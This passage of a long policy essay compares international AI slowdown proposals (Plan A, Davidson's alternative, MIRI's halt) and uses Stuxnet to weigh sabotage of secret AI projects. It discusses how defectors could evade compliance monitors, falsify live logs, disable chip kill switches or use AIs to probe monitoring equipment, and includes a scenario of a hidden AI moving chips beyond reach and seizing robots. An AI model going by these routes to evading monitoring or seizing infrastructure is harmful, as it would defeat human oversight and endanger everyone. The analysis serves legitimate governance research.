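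A hidden outsider gets none of this growth. If it had 0.5 percent of the world's computing power in 2030 and added nothing, its share would fall to 0.00005 percent by 2040. The United States would then have about 35 percent, 700,000 times as much, and China about 20 percent. The buildup that shrinks the outsider's share also gives both governments the means to break out themselves.

A defector could also adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once, because companies must publish their new algorithms before regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would become able to run a fast intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected that another was about to.

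### What the result depends on

Davidson's speed-ups depend mostly on the fivefold estimate. If quadrupling the chips doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, ten times the chips make research only 3.2 times faster. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take under different assumptions, and how much slower a hidden project would be with 1/200 of the sanctioned side's chips.

| Speed-up from ten times the chips | Explosion with 2033's chips | Explosion with 2040's chips | Hidden project's slowdown |
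|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 days | 23 days | 5 times |
| 3.2 (Gan) | 37 days | 4 days | 14 times |
| 5 (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours | 41 times |

The more AI progress depends on chips, the slower hidden projects are, but the more dangerous the stockpile is, because it would allow a faster breakout from inside the agreement. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main projects to get there in a few months.

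The shortest times in the table are hard to believe, because chips cannot speed up everything. Some experiments take a week, and researchers may need the result before they can design the next one. If 5 percent of the original year's work had to happen in real time, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Nobody has tested whether the fivefold rule holds over a ten-thousandfold increase in chips. But even 19 days would give governments very little time to notice a breakout, agree on what it was and respond.

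The extra risk also depends on how dangerous an explosion would have been without the agreement. Davidson points out that if it were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up 100 times could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent and a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could make one happen. However, a breakout in 2035 would follow several years of safety research that nobody would have had in 2030, though a defector in a hurry might not use it.

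### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. Its remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each side can destroy the other's new data centers if the agreement breaks down.

The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need a regular coded message from the rival government to keep working. If China concluded that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop sending the messages and move to seize the sites. The Americans running them would presumably destroy the chips before China could take them. China would not have to risk a world war by firing missiles at data centers outside Washington.

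Kokotajlo recommends both methods, because someone might hack the coded messages, while an army next door is harder to get around. He thinks that if Canada or Mongolia refused, other countries would accept in return for money, part ownership of the data centers or some influence over AI.

Each side would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", outside the other's reach. The reserves would match what countries owned before the agreement, which Davidson gives as 80 percent American, 8 percent Chinese and 12 percent everyone else's. Destroying the rest would return the world to roughly its earlier stock of chips, but the published methods and any copies of the newest AI would survive. The race that followed would therefore probably still be faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

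### Noticing and stopping a breakout in time

Davidson doubts that monitors could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough. If they took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. A defector might also copy its newest models and methods just before it lost its data centers, which would give it a decisive head start in the race to rebuild. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere make their AIs refuse such work, but admits that people trying to strengthen the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

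Kokotajlo relies on total research transparency to catch violations quickly, since rival companies and governments would have strong reasons to read the research data centers' live logs closely. Monthly audits would leave a company a month to do as it liked, which by Davidson's figures is long enough for two explosions in 2033. Live logs are a good safeguard against a company that breaks the rules openly or disguises its work badly, but they would be much less effective against one that had found a way to falsify them.

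Plan A's limit on outgoing data would help contain a theft, since copying a large model would take two months or more, much longer than the explosion would take in 2033. But a description of a new method might fit on a few pages, which would get out in seconds. A defector that had already defeated the monitors might also have removed the limit.

Destroying the data centers would have to be just as quick. Davidson imagines a defector that secretly disables the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupts the rival's armed forces and flies in troops to defend the data centers. One precaution would be to forbid each country from keeping military forces near its own data centers.

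The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it might have to put some of its data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then stop a European breakout only with China's help, and it could not stop one that Europe and China had planned together. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who may destroy what, and thinks it is very plausible that they would fail.

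### Why the nuclear analogy is weak

Davidson worries most that governments would be able to destroy the data centers but choose not to. The name of the arrangement recalls mutual assured destruction, under which the United States and Russia each refrain from launching nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. In Plan A, a government would destroy data centers to enforce the agreement, so fear of retaliation would discourage enforcement. If nuclear deterrence is a guide, probably nobody would destroy any data centers, even after one side had started an intelligence explosion.

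If the United States defects, China can either destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destruction would immediately and certainly hurt Chinese citizens and companies, and it might not help China win, since the Americans would be ahead and could have saved their newest work. It would also leave China with only its reserves, reducing its computing power from more than half of the American total to a tenth.

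If the United States defected, China would have to destroy its chip factories and robots as well as its data centers, because otherwise it could soon rebuild. The United States would do the same to China in return. Plan A puts the factories and robots in special zones so that they can be destroyed, and by the mid-2030s those zones could hold most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

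The decision depends on how likely the enforcing government thinks a disaster is. Suppose destruction would cost China 40 percent of what it would lose in a disaster, meaning either loss of control of AI or American domination. If destruction removed the danger completely, China should go ahead only when it thought the chance of disaster was above 40 percent. If the defector's head start left a 20 percent chance of disaster even after destruction, the threshold would rise to 60 percent. These numbers are invented. The threshold also rises as more of the economy depends on AI.

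Threatening to destroy chips is at least better than the threat in Gan's model, which is to resume the race. The governments that most fear a race are the least willing to resume one, but they should be the most willing to destroy chips. Their fear might not last, though. A new president might be less afraid, and years of successful safety research would make disaster look less likely, so the agreement's success would weaken the threat that enforces it.

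A missile launch also shows up on radar within minutes, and few people would argue about what it was, whereas the sign of a breakout might be an unusual training run that experts interpret differently. A government could use the power to destroy chips for other reasons, too. If its economy depended less on chips than its rival's did, it might gain by destroying everyone's chips, which gives the rival a reason not to sign.

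Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be enormous and considers this an advantage. Governments would threaten destruction over tariffs if the losses were small. With losses this large, they would save the threat for something they feared more, such as an intelligence explosion that could leave them powerless, and handle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

Kokotajlo also describes one way the penalty could fail. In this scenario, several years into the agreement, a new American president favors faster AI, and companies say that recent research shows a safe way to reach superintelligence. Other governments are unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck the world economy, so they back down and hope the companies are right. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than no agreement, because everyone would have had years to study the danger and criticize the companies' arguments.

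That reply is fair for an open breakout, in which governments have time to argue, but it does not address the secret breakout that worries Davidson, where a few days of hesitation could decide the result. Davidson suggests the drastic step of letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval.

### Freezing chips and advancing through software

The alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If such an agreement failed, everyone could start building chips again, but that would take time. Davidson leans toward starting this way, though without much confidence. Kokotajlo calls it a "very reasonable alternative" and would be very happy with it.

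The drawback of relying on better methods is that, unlike chips, they leak to secret projects. Suppose the sanctioned side multiplies its effective computing power by 100. If it does so by adding chips, a hidden project gains nothing. If it does so through better methods, and two-thirds of the improvement leaks (counted in doublings), the hidden project's effective computing power rises about 22-fold. A project that began with 1/200 of the sanctioned side's computing power would then have about one-ninth of what the sanctioned side started with. The AI Futures Project estimates that 14 percent would leak under its strictest secrecy regime, in which case the gain would be about twofold.

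Davidson suggests that governments could limit the damage by improving security, favoring methods that work only on a very large number of chips, and designing the approved chips and software together so that the software runs badly on other chips. Nobody has shown that the last two would work at this scale. Strict secrecy would also mean giving up the openness that Plan A uses to catch dangerous research.

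Kokotajlo has other reasons for preferring chips. One is a suspicion that most of the danger of losing control comes from new kinds of AI rather than from larger or more numerous copies of familiar ones. Another is that extra chips can supply the computing power that safer methods may need. If a safer method needed ten times as much, growth at Plan A's early rate would make up the difference in about 17 months. With no new chips, using that method would slow development tenfold. A commenter on Davidson's essay on Forethought's site added that software progress is less predictable, since someone might suddenly discover a far more efficient way to train AI, and that governments would find it harder to agree on which research to allow.

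The two sides also disagree about which choice is easier to undo. Davidson argues that a regime starting with software can add chips later, while one starting with chips would have to persuade people to destroy very valuable property. Kokotajlo replies that governments can destroy a data center but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Both are right, so the choice depends on whether governments would destroy the data centers. If they would not, Plan A's progress is no more reversible than software, and it leaves a much faster explosion possible.

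### The odds that the agreement fails

One member of the AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Another estimates only about a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement or is on course to, and therefore considers a breakdown the bigger risk, even though a breakdown would turn out slightly better on average.

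If the risk were the same every year, an agreement that started in 2029 would have a 24 percent chance of failing by 2033 and a further 26 percent chance by 2039. About half of the risk would come after the world's computing power had grown a hundredfold. A failure would not necessarily lead to a race, since governments might only enforce the rules less strictly. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. That fits the 50 percent estimate only if no more than about 30 percent of failures end in catastrophe.

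The AI Futures Project has also run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with the two governments already interested in such a deal. Kokotajlo recalls that roughly two went wrong in a similar way. In the one he describes most fully, governments limited the computing power used for AI development but did not require open research. Safety work made little progress, and a couple of years later a new administration removed the limits. The country's companies then raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. Players may be more reckless than real officials, but that breakout came from a change of government, which inspectors could not have prevented.

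## MIRI's proposed halt, a regime with no leading project

Plan A and Davidson's alternative both let AI keep improving and need the sanctioned side to stay ahead of anyone who cheats. MIRI's governance team would stop the improvement instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. No project would be in front, so safety would depend on finding cheats and stopping them.

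### What governments would forbid

Under the agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor every run above 10²². Both thresholds are low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place would have to move them to a monitored site. At the rate Epoch AI assumes for a national project, 16 H100-equivalents would need about 18 months to perform 10²⁴ operations.

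People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build narrow systems for uses such as medical diagnosis. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would track chips and review research. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead.

### Why a leader would add to the danger

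MIRI's researchers think a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. If so, it is the clearest case of absolute harm, and a sanctioned project that built one to guard against secret projects would itself cause the disaster. Licensing the project would not help, because regulators don't know how to make such a system safe either.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt leaves a 10 percent chance that someone secretly builds a superintelligence, and that such a system has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The risk under the halt is then 5 percent. If a leader built a superintelligence first and that removed all danger from secret projects, this would be safer than the halt only if the leader's own system had less than a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. People who expect careful developers to get the risk that low should prefer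 a leader, but MIRI thinks no developer is close to doing so.

Plan A would hold AI at expert level for years and use it for safety research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario argued that a deal is much less beneficial if nobody advances AI or uses it heavily in the meantime. Scher and colleagues reply that AI weak enough to be safe may not solve the safety problem quickly, and that AI strong enough to solve it may already be beyond control. Neither side can test its view without building such systems.

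A partial halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

### The chips that would escape

One member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Some owners would hide chips before the agreement began, and others might pool gaming chips, though inspectors would have a good chance of noticing that.

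Plan A focuses mostly on the hidden share of the world's computing power, which shrinks as everyone else builds more. Scher and colleagues focus on the absolute number of hidden chips, because a cluster large enough to train a lethal system is just as dangerous when it is a small part of the total. They therefore want governments to track down existing chips as well as new ones.

By that standard, the guess is not very comforting. At Epoch AI's rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 22 hours. So even under the halt, a hidden project that knew the methods could train something like today's models in about three months. MIRI hopes the project would not get much further.

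### Freezing the methods

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and monitor single chips after two and a half. Soon after that, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

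Governments would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips and on training across scattered machines. To check compliance, they would interview researchers and put auditors inside companies. OpenAI, for example, might become a business that only builds products on existing models, with American and Chinese auditors on site. The United States already keeps two government inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

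Inspectors would also compare the code for any training run above 10²² operations with a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of banned research, so a secret project could not test its ideas at scale in a declared data center, though it could still test them on hidden chips.

The team member who guessed at the number of hidden chips also guessed that progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. Watching 500 people is much easier than watching a million buildings, but MIRI has not settled exactly which research to ban. The guess also assumes that humans do the research. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and a hidden project with copies of such models would need fewer of those 500 researchers.

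Scher and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that the halt has to begin before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and the draft has no controls on running models. When they wrote it, they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that is harder to believe a year later.

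### Worn-out chips and the threat of force

Chips break down with use, and a secret project could not easily replace them if inspectors watched every chip factory. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. One commenter on AI 2040 thought most fail after about five years. If a fifth of them failed each year, a project that began with 100,000 chips would have about 33,000 after five years and 11,000 after ten. Its methods would have to improve by 25 percent a year just to make up for the losses. A patient owner could slow the decline by keeping some chips in storage.

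States outside the agreement would face the same shortage. MIRI expects the coalition to deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop them from renting its data centers. A state with few chips might eventually compensate with better methods, but MIRI thinks that would take many years. One reader worried about drug cartels, which have money and could buy chips that nobody had a legal use for. MIRI's team replied that chips would keep their value because running existing models would still be legal.

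Enforcement would begin with sanctions and could end with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. An accused government would have five days to respond. The same team member says a frightened coalition might warn that a country unable to prove it has stopped dangerous work will lose its AI infrastructure to an attack, even if it regards the attack as grounds for war. MIRI expects that leaders who believe the danger is existential would be willing to carry out this threat.

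That threat is credible against a small country but much less so against China and the United States, which would run the agreement. Because the council decides by consensus, a finding against either country would apparently need its own vote. Baruch tried to abolish the veto over punishment in 1946, but MIRI's draft gives one to each of the countries most likely to cheat. Members could act on their own evidence and face the council's review afterward, but then one nuclear power would be attacking another.

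### Whether a secret project gains more when everyone else stands still

The AI Futures Project describes alternatives to Plan A, including Plan S, a long shutdown of frontier AI. In the discussion of the scenario, a reader proposed a stricter version in which governments would also destroy many of the existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that if such a deal collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again.

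One Plan A author thought MIRI's proposed halt might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with secret projects. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a thousandth as many research chips as the sanctioned side in 2029, and its share would shrink every year. Under a halt, the same project might be the most advanced on earth. The author imagined a 2040 in which negotiations over how to restart AI safely are dragging on and a hidden project has made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. In this scenario, the project is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later.

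Chip wear weakens this scenario more than it first appears. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, a tenfold improvement in methods would barely offset ten years of losses, and a hundredfold improvement would leave the project with about 11 times the effective computing power it started with. But the basic point still holds, since without a leading project even slow progress puts the cheat ahead.

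The reader answered that being ahead would be worth less in a world without advanced chips or robots. A smarter AI there would have to build its own factories before it could build an army, and other governments would notice and bomb them. In Plan A's world, the factories, robots and drones would already exist. A secret AI could plan to move a few percent of the declared chips out of easy reach of attack and connect them to the robots. Three percent of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario's 2029 would be 6 million, 60 times as many as the hidden project had. The reader also put the chance that spies would find the project at over 70 percent.

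Whether the reader is right depends on what the AI needs to do harm. Conquest takes machines, so a world with few of them is safer from it, unless the AI can build weapons from scratch in a basement, as the reader acknowledged. A pathogen takes a small laboratory, and a cyberattack takes only computers. The halted world would be more exposed to both, since its defenders would have no better AI than they had when the halt began. In Plan A's world, however, the robots and data centers would have guards with their own AI, a point the reader largely ignores. The objector did not think the answer was obvious either way.

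Under MIRI's agreement, governments would keep the declared chips running under supervision. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that openly broke the agreement might therefore build superintelligence quickly, whereas destroying the chips and factories could impose a delay of a decade or more. They accepted the shorter delay to make the plan easier to adopt. Keeping the chips also gives the coalition a potential lead, since it could restart training with far more hardware than any secret project, but doing so would end the halt. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden superintelligence against the risk of building one themselves.

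| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, falling as chips wear out | About 1 million at the median, if the world has 200 million in 2029 |
| Time to danger | No published estimate; one critic's story, which assumes a stricter shutdown from 2030, puts superintelligence in the mid-2040s | About a 10 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI, undetected, before 2040 |
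| What the violator gains | Possibly the best AI in the world, with few other chips or robots to seize | AI that is probably no better than the sanctioned side's, with many chips and robots to seize |
| What the enforcer needs | Very good detection, control over research, and the will to use force without better AI | A large lead in chips, slow progress in methods, and the will to destroy data centers if the deal fails |

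### A shadow project

After a ten-year halt on frontier training, the governments enforcing it would also not know what a secret project could produce with 100,000 chips and a decade of forbidden research. Some commenters on MIRI's proposal suggested finding out through a closely supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a secret project might have. Inspectors could then judge how urgent it was to find secret projects and whether the limits on training were still low enough.

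The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted their Authority to study atomic explosives for much the same reason. MIRI's team member has mixed feelings about copying them. Sometimes the team member worries that the supervised project might build the very thing that everyone feared a secret one would build. At other times, the idea seems similar to hiring hackers to test a company's defenses. The team member reasons that if supervisors could safely oversee work that approached superintelligence, the world could enforce safety rules on everyone and would not need a halt. The team member takes no firm position and would leave the question to the negotiators.

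The shadow project's planners would also have to guess how many chips its rival had. MIRI's range runs from 10,000 to 500,000, a factor of 50. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, as Gan assumes, a project at the top of that range would work about seven times as fast as one at the bottom. A shadow project with 500,000 chips could be years ahead of its rival and would be creating dangerous methods that did not yet exist anywhere else. One with 10,000 chips might progress more slowly than its rival and give false reassurance. In either case its discoveries could leak, and the governments that staffed it would be the most likely to steal them.

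MIRI's draft already contains a more modest version. The technical body could securely test new AI models to decide whether the limits on training should change. It would keep the details secret by default, and its director could tighten a limit immediately for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Such tests would show what known methods can do with a given amount of computing power, but would not reveal a method that only the secret project had found.

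## Stuxnet and the limits of sabotage

Sabotage appeals to enforcers because it might stop a secret project without starting a war. MIRI's coalition could resort to cyberattacks, and in *AI 2027* the United States uses them against DeepCent. The best-known real case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged machines at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Outside experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. A researcher at the security firm VirusBlokAda announced its discovery in July 2010.

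Natanz enriches uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the rare form that sustains a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium can fuel a power station, and further enrichment makes it usable in a bomb. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges in ways that could break them and disabled the warnings that would have alerted the operators. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so employees may have unknowingly carried the malware in.

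### The damage

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They worked for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Their figure is a little over a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges at the plant in November 2009, when the number peaked.

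Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted the machines every few months. The counts below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), its February and September 2010 reports, and a November 2010 report that the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010) reproduces. *The Pleasures of Self-Deception* (Jones, 2011) uses IAEA data to calculate the average output over roughly the three months before each date.

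| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges in use | Low-enriched uranium per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 57 kg |
| January 29, 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 78 kg |
| August 28, 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 80 kg |
| November 5, 2010 | 8,426 | up to 4,816 | 91 kg |

The centrifuges at Natanz were linked in groups called cascades, usually of 164 machines each. Iran was running 30 cascades in May 2009 and only 24 by November. At the end of January 2010, inspectors found that Iran had disconnected machines in 11 cascades, all in the same section of the plant. Output still rose by about 45 percent around the start of 2010, because Iran was getting about 75 percent more from each working centrifuge.

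The evidence that Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz is circumstantial. The timing fits, and settings in the code match the model of centrifuge used there. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the control equipment that Stuxnet targeted. The centrifuges also failed at rates of up to 10 percent a year in normal use, so the attack may have destroyed only about as many as the plant would lose in an ordinary year. Bad manufacturing could also explain a wave of failures, but not why the centrifuges first ran for months without trouble.

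Iranian officials contradicted each other. The head of Iran's atomic agency said in November 2010 that his staff had caught the malware before it did any harm. Days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". Earlier in November, inspectors had found no cascades in use, though Iran had 28 running again within six days. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet had caused this stoppage too, but nobody outside Iran knew.

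### How much time it bought

Estimates of the delay range from nothing to more than five years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, concluded that the 2009 attack was ineffective and badly timed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found "no setback during that period" and thought that Iran had gained overall, because the attack taught it to protect its plants while the rest of the world believed the program was in trouble. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reported, however, that intelligence agencies insisted Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production.

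Jones allowed for a delay of at most four months, because Iran had run 20 to 23 percent fewer cascades for about 18 months. He thought even this delay had not really happened, because output rose. Albright and colleagues took a middle position in February 2011. In a passage the Iran Times quoted, they wrote that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium.

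American officials claimed a longer delay, of 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet: The World's First Cyber... Boomerang?*, an article in a student journal. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested five years or more.

Output rose, as Barzashka and Jones say, but Stuxnet's effect is the difference between that output and what Iran would have produced without the attack. If all 30 cascades of May 2009 had run as productively as the 23 in use in August 2010, they would have made about 104 kilograms a month instead of 80. From late November 2009 to early August 2010, the shortfall would be about 200 kilograms, or two and a half months of actual production. This estimate probably overstates Stuxnet's effect because it attributes every idle cascade to the malware. Iran also had thousands of installed centrifuges that it was not using, so something other than a shortage of machines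 may have limited production.

A delay of a few months is hard to reconcile with claims that Iran was set back by years. US officials said in 2010 that technical problems at Natanz had left Iran three to five years from a bomb, up from earlier estimates of a year or less. Jones pointed out that losing a fifth of the cascades could not make the work take three to five times as long. By August 2010, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium to make one bomb if it enriched the material further.

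Jones thought officials were deceiving themselves, and he compared them to British analysts in the 1930s. A treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and British intelligence learned that Germany's *Bismarck* was too large to comply. The analysts decided that the ship must sit unusually high in the water, which would keep it under the limit. They took this to mean that Germany had built it to fight Russia. The ship actually displaced 45,000 tons. A leader that sabotaged a secret AI project would face the same temptation to believe good news, and it would know much less about the project than the IAEA knew about Natanz.

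### What the attackers needed

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that turning malware into a weapon that breaks machinery is complicated enough to give strong countries a small additional advantage over weak ones. Some commentators saw Stuxnet as proof of the opposite, that computers let weak countries hurt strong ones. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange of letters, Lindsay cited a report that the Bush administration had authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That sum covered more than Stuxnet but excluded the staff and infrastructure that American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had.

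The attackers also knew a great deal about the plant. Iran had never let IAEA inspectors see its control equipment closely enough to identify it, so if Stuxnet's target was Natanz, its makers knew things the inspectors did not. Albright and colleagues thought only an insider could have supplied so much detail.

Lindsay also argues that Stuxnet worked only as long as the Iranians did not know about it, so its makers could not risk doing too much damage at once. They reduced the plant's efficiency instead of trying to wreck it. Ralph Langner, a security expert who analyzed the code, estimated that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack, according to *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013).

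Lucas Kello, the other correspondent, believed that digital weapons had changed international conflict and were enormously expensive to defend against. Lindsay replied that Iran had neglected cheap precautions such as changing default passwords, and that security researchers around the world gave it free advice and repairs after they found Stuxnet. Rebecca Slayton, who compared the costs, also concluded that Stuxnet had probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and had been relatively ineffective.

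The evidence is biased because the public learns only about sabotage that somebody discovers. A better-hidden attack on such an unreliable machine might still pass for bad workmanship. Stuxnet was the only known cyberattack to have damaged physical infrastructure when Lindsay wrote in 2014, which suggests that such attacks were either rare or very well hidden.

### How Iran responded

Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, although international sanctions barred it from buying nuclear equipment. Albright and colleagues thought the loss might still matter in the long run. They estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, so it had enough left for 2,000 to 5,000 more. By that estimate, replacing the centrifuges broken in the attack used up between a fifth and a half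 of the remaining materials.

The program kept growing anyway. Enriched uranium output was higher still in 2011, though *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that Iran needed disproportionately more machines to produce it. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Parts of the program stopped growing only when Iran agreed to a temporary freeze during negotiations in November 2013.

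Iran had also begun to build a second plant before Stuxnet appeared. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about Fordow, a site near Qom designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, three-quarters as many as Natanz was then using. Iranian officials said they had chosen the site in 2007, after threats of military attack, so that enrichment could continue if somebody struck Natanz. They may have had other motives, but the explanation is plausible. If it is true, the threat of attack helped to produce a hidden site. The Iran Times quotes Albright and colleagues as hoping that Stuxnet would discourage Iran from building secret plants.

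Saboteurs struck Natanz again by other means. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new workshop for assembling centrifuges, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. In April 2021 a blackout damaged centrifuges, which can break if they lose power suddenly. Between the two attacks, the IAEA (2020) reported that Iran was using 5,060 centrifuges of the old type at Natanz and had started up 174 of a newer one. Ten years after Stuxnet, the plant was running more centrifuges than when that attack began.

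### What better AI would change

Better AI would mainly reduce the skilled labor that sabotage requires. Stuxnet exploited unpublished software flaws, and finding such flaws used to take scarce experts. Claude Mythos found thousands of them in weeks. A leader with models like it could prepare attacks on many kinds of equipment at once and quickly prepare another when the target repaired a flaw. But the target could also use AI to find its own weak points, and models good enough to do so are free to download. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean toward thinking attackers have the advantage but have not reached a consensus, and it does not predict which side AI will favor.

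A hidden data center might also be easier to understand than Natanz was. Iran's plant combined imported and homemade equipment that outsiders had never examined. A secret AI project would probably use commercial chips and cooling systems that the leader also owned, so the leader could rehearse an attack in its own buildings. The leader would still need to know how the hidden site was set up. If the owners had disconnected it from the internet and replaced most of the staff with AI, few people would be left to describe the equipment or unknowingly carry in malware.

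AI would not remove the conflict between doing damage and staying hidden. Suppose that methods improve sixfold a year and two-thirds of the improvement leaks to the secret project, as Plan A's writers estimate for open research. If sabotage permanently destroys a fraction d of the project's chips, the project reaches any given level of ability later by

ln(1/(1 − d)) / (0.67 × ln 6) years.

Losing a tenth of its chips, similar to the share of centrifuges that Natanz lost, would delay the project by about a month. Losing half would delay it by seven months, and losing nine-tenths by almost two years. So damage small enough to look like ordinary failures would gain very little time, and damage large enough to cause a long delay would be obvious. Secretly spoiling a model's training could be more effective, because developers are used to disappointing results and might blame themselves. But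 developers who tested their models carefully would eventually notice that something was wrong.

Sabotage might still work better against a secret AI project than it did against Iran, because a regime that controlled chip factories could stop the project from replacing what it lost. Even a leader with mediocre AI would have this advantage, since it comes from the regime. But the leader would lose more if the sabotage were discovered. Iran had already declared Natanz to inspectors, so finding Stuxnet did not reveal that foreigners knew about the plant. The owners of a secret data center who found malware would know that somebody had located them, and could move their remaining chips.

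The leader would first have to learn that the site existed. It might try to avoid this by releasing malware that spreads by itself and attacks only certain equipment. Stuxnet infected many computers outside Natanz and checked for particular equipment before acting. But its target was very unusual, and a hidden AI cluster may look from the inside like thousands of legitimate data centers. Malware that attacked all of them would do far more harm than the secret project, and security researchers would find it more easily if it spread widely.

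Another way is to tamper with goods before delivery, so that the buyers take them to the hidden site themselves. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish equipment used at Natanz's pilot plant, which did limited damage. A leader that made most of the world's chips could do this more easily, but it would still need to know which shipments were going to the secret project, and it could do nothing about chips hidden years earlier.

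Fordow was vulnerable to this kind of interference because several governments had discovered it through intelligence work before it had any centrifuges. They gave the IAEA details of its design, which matched what inspectors later saw. Without that intelligence, even a perfect version of Stuxnet would have left 3,000 centrifuges untouched.

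## Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

A threat of sabotage might stop a project without anyone having to carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* bases a policy on that hope. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. Every government can foresee this, so none should try.

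### Why its proponents call it the default

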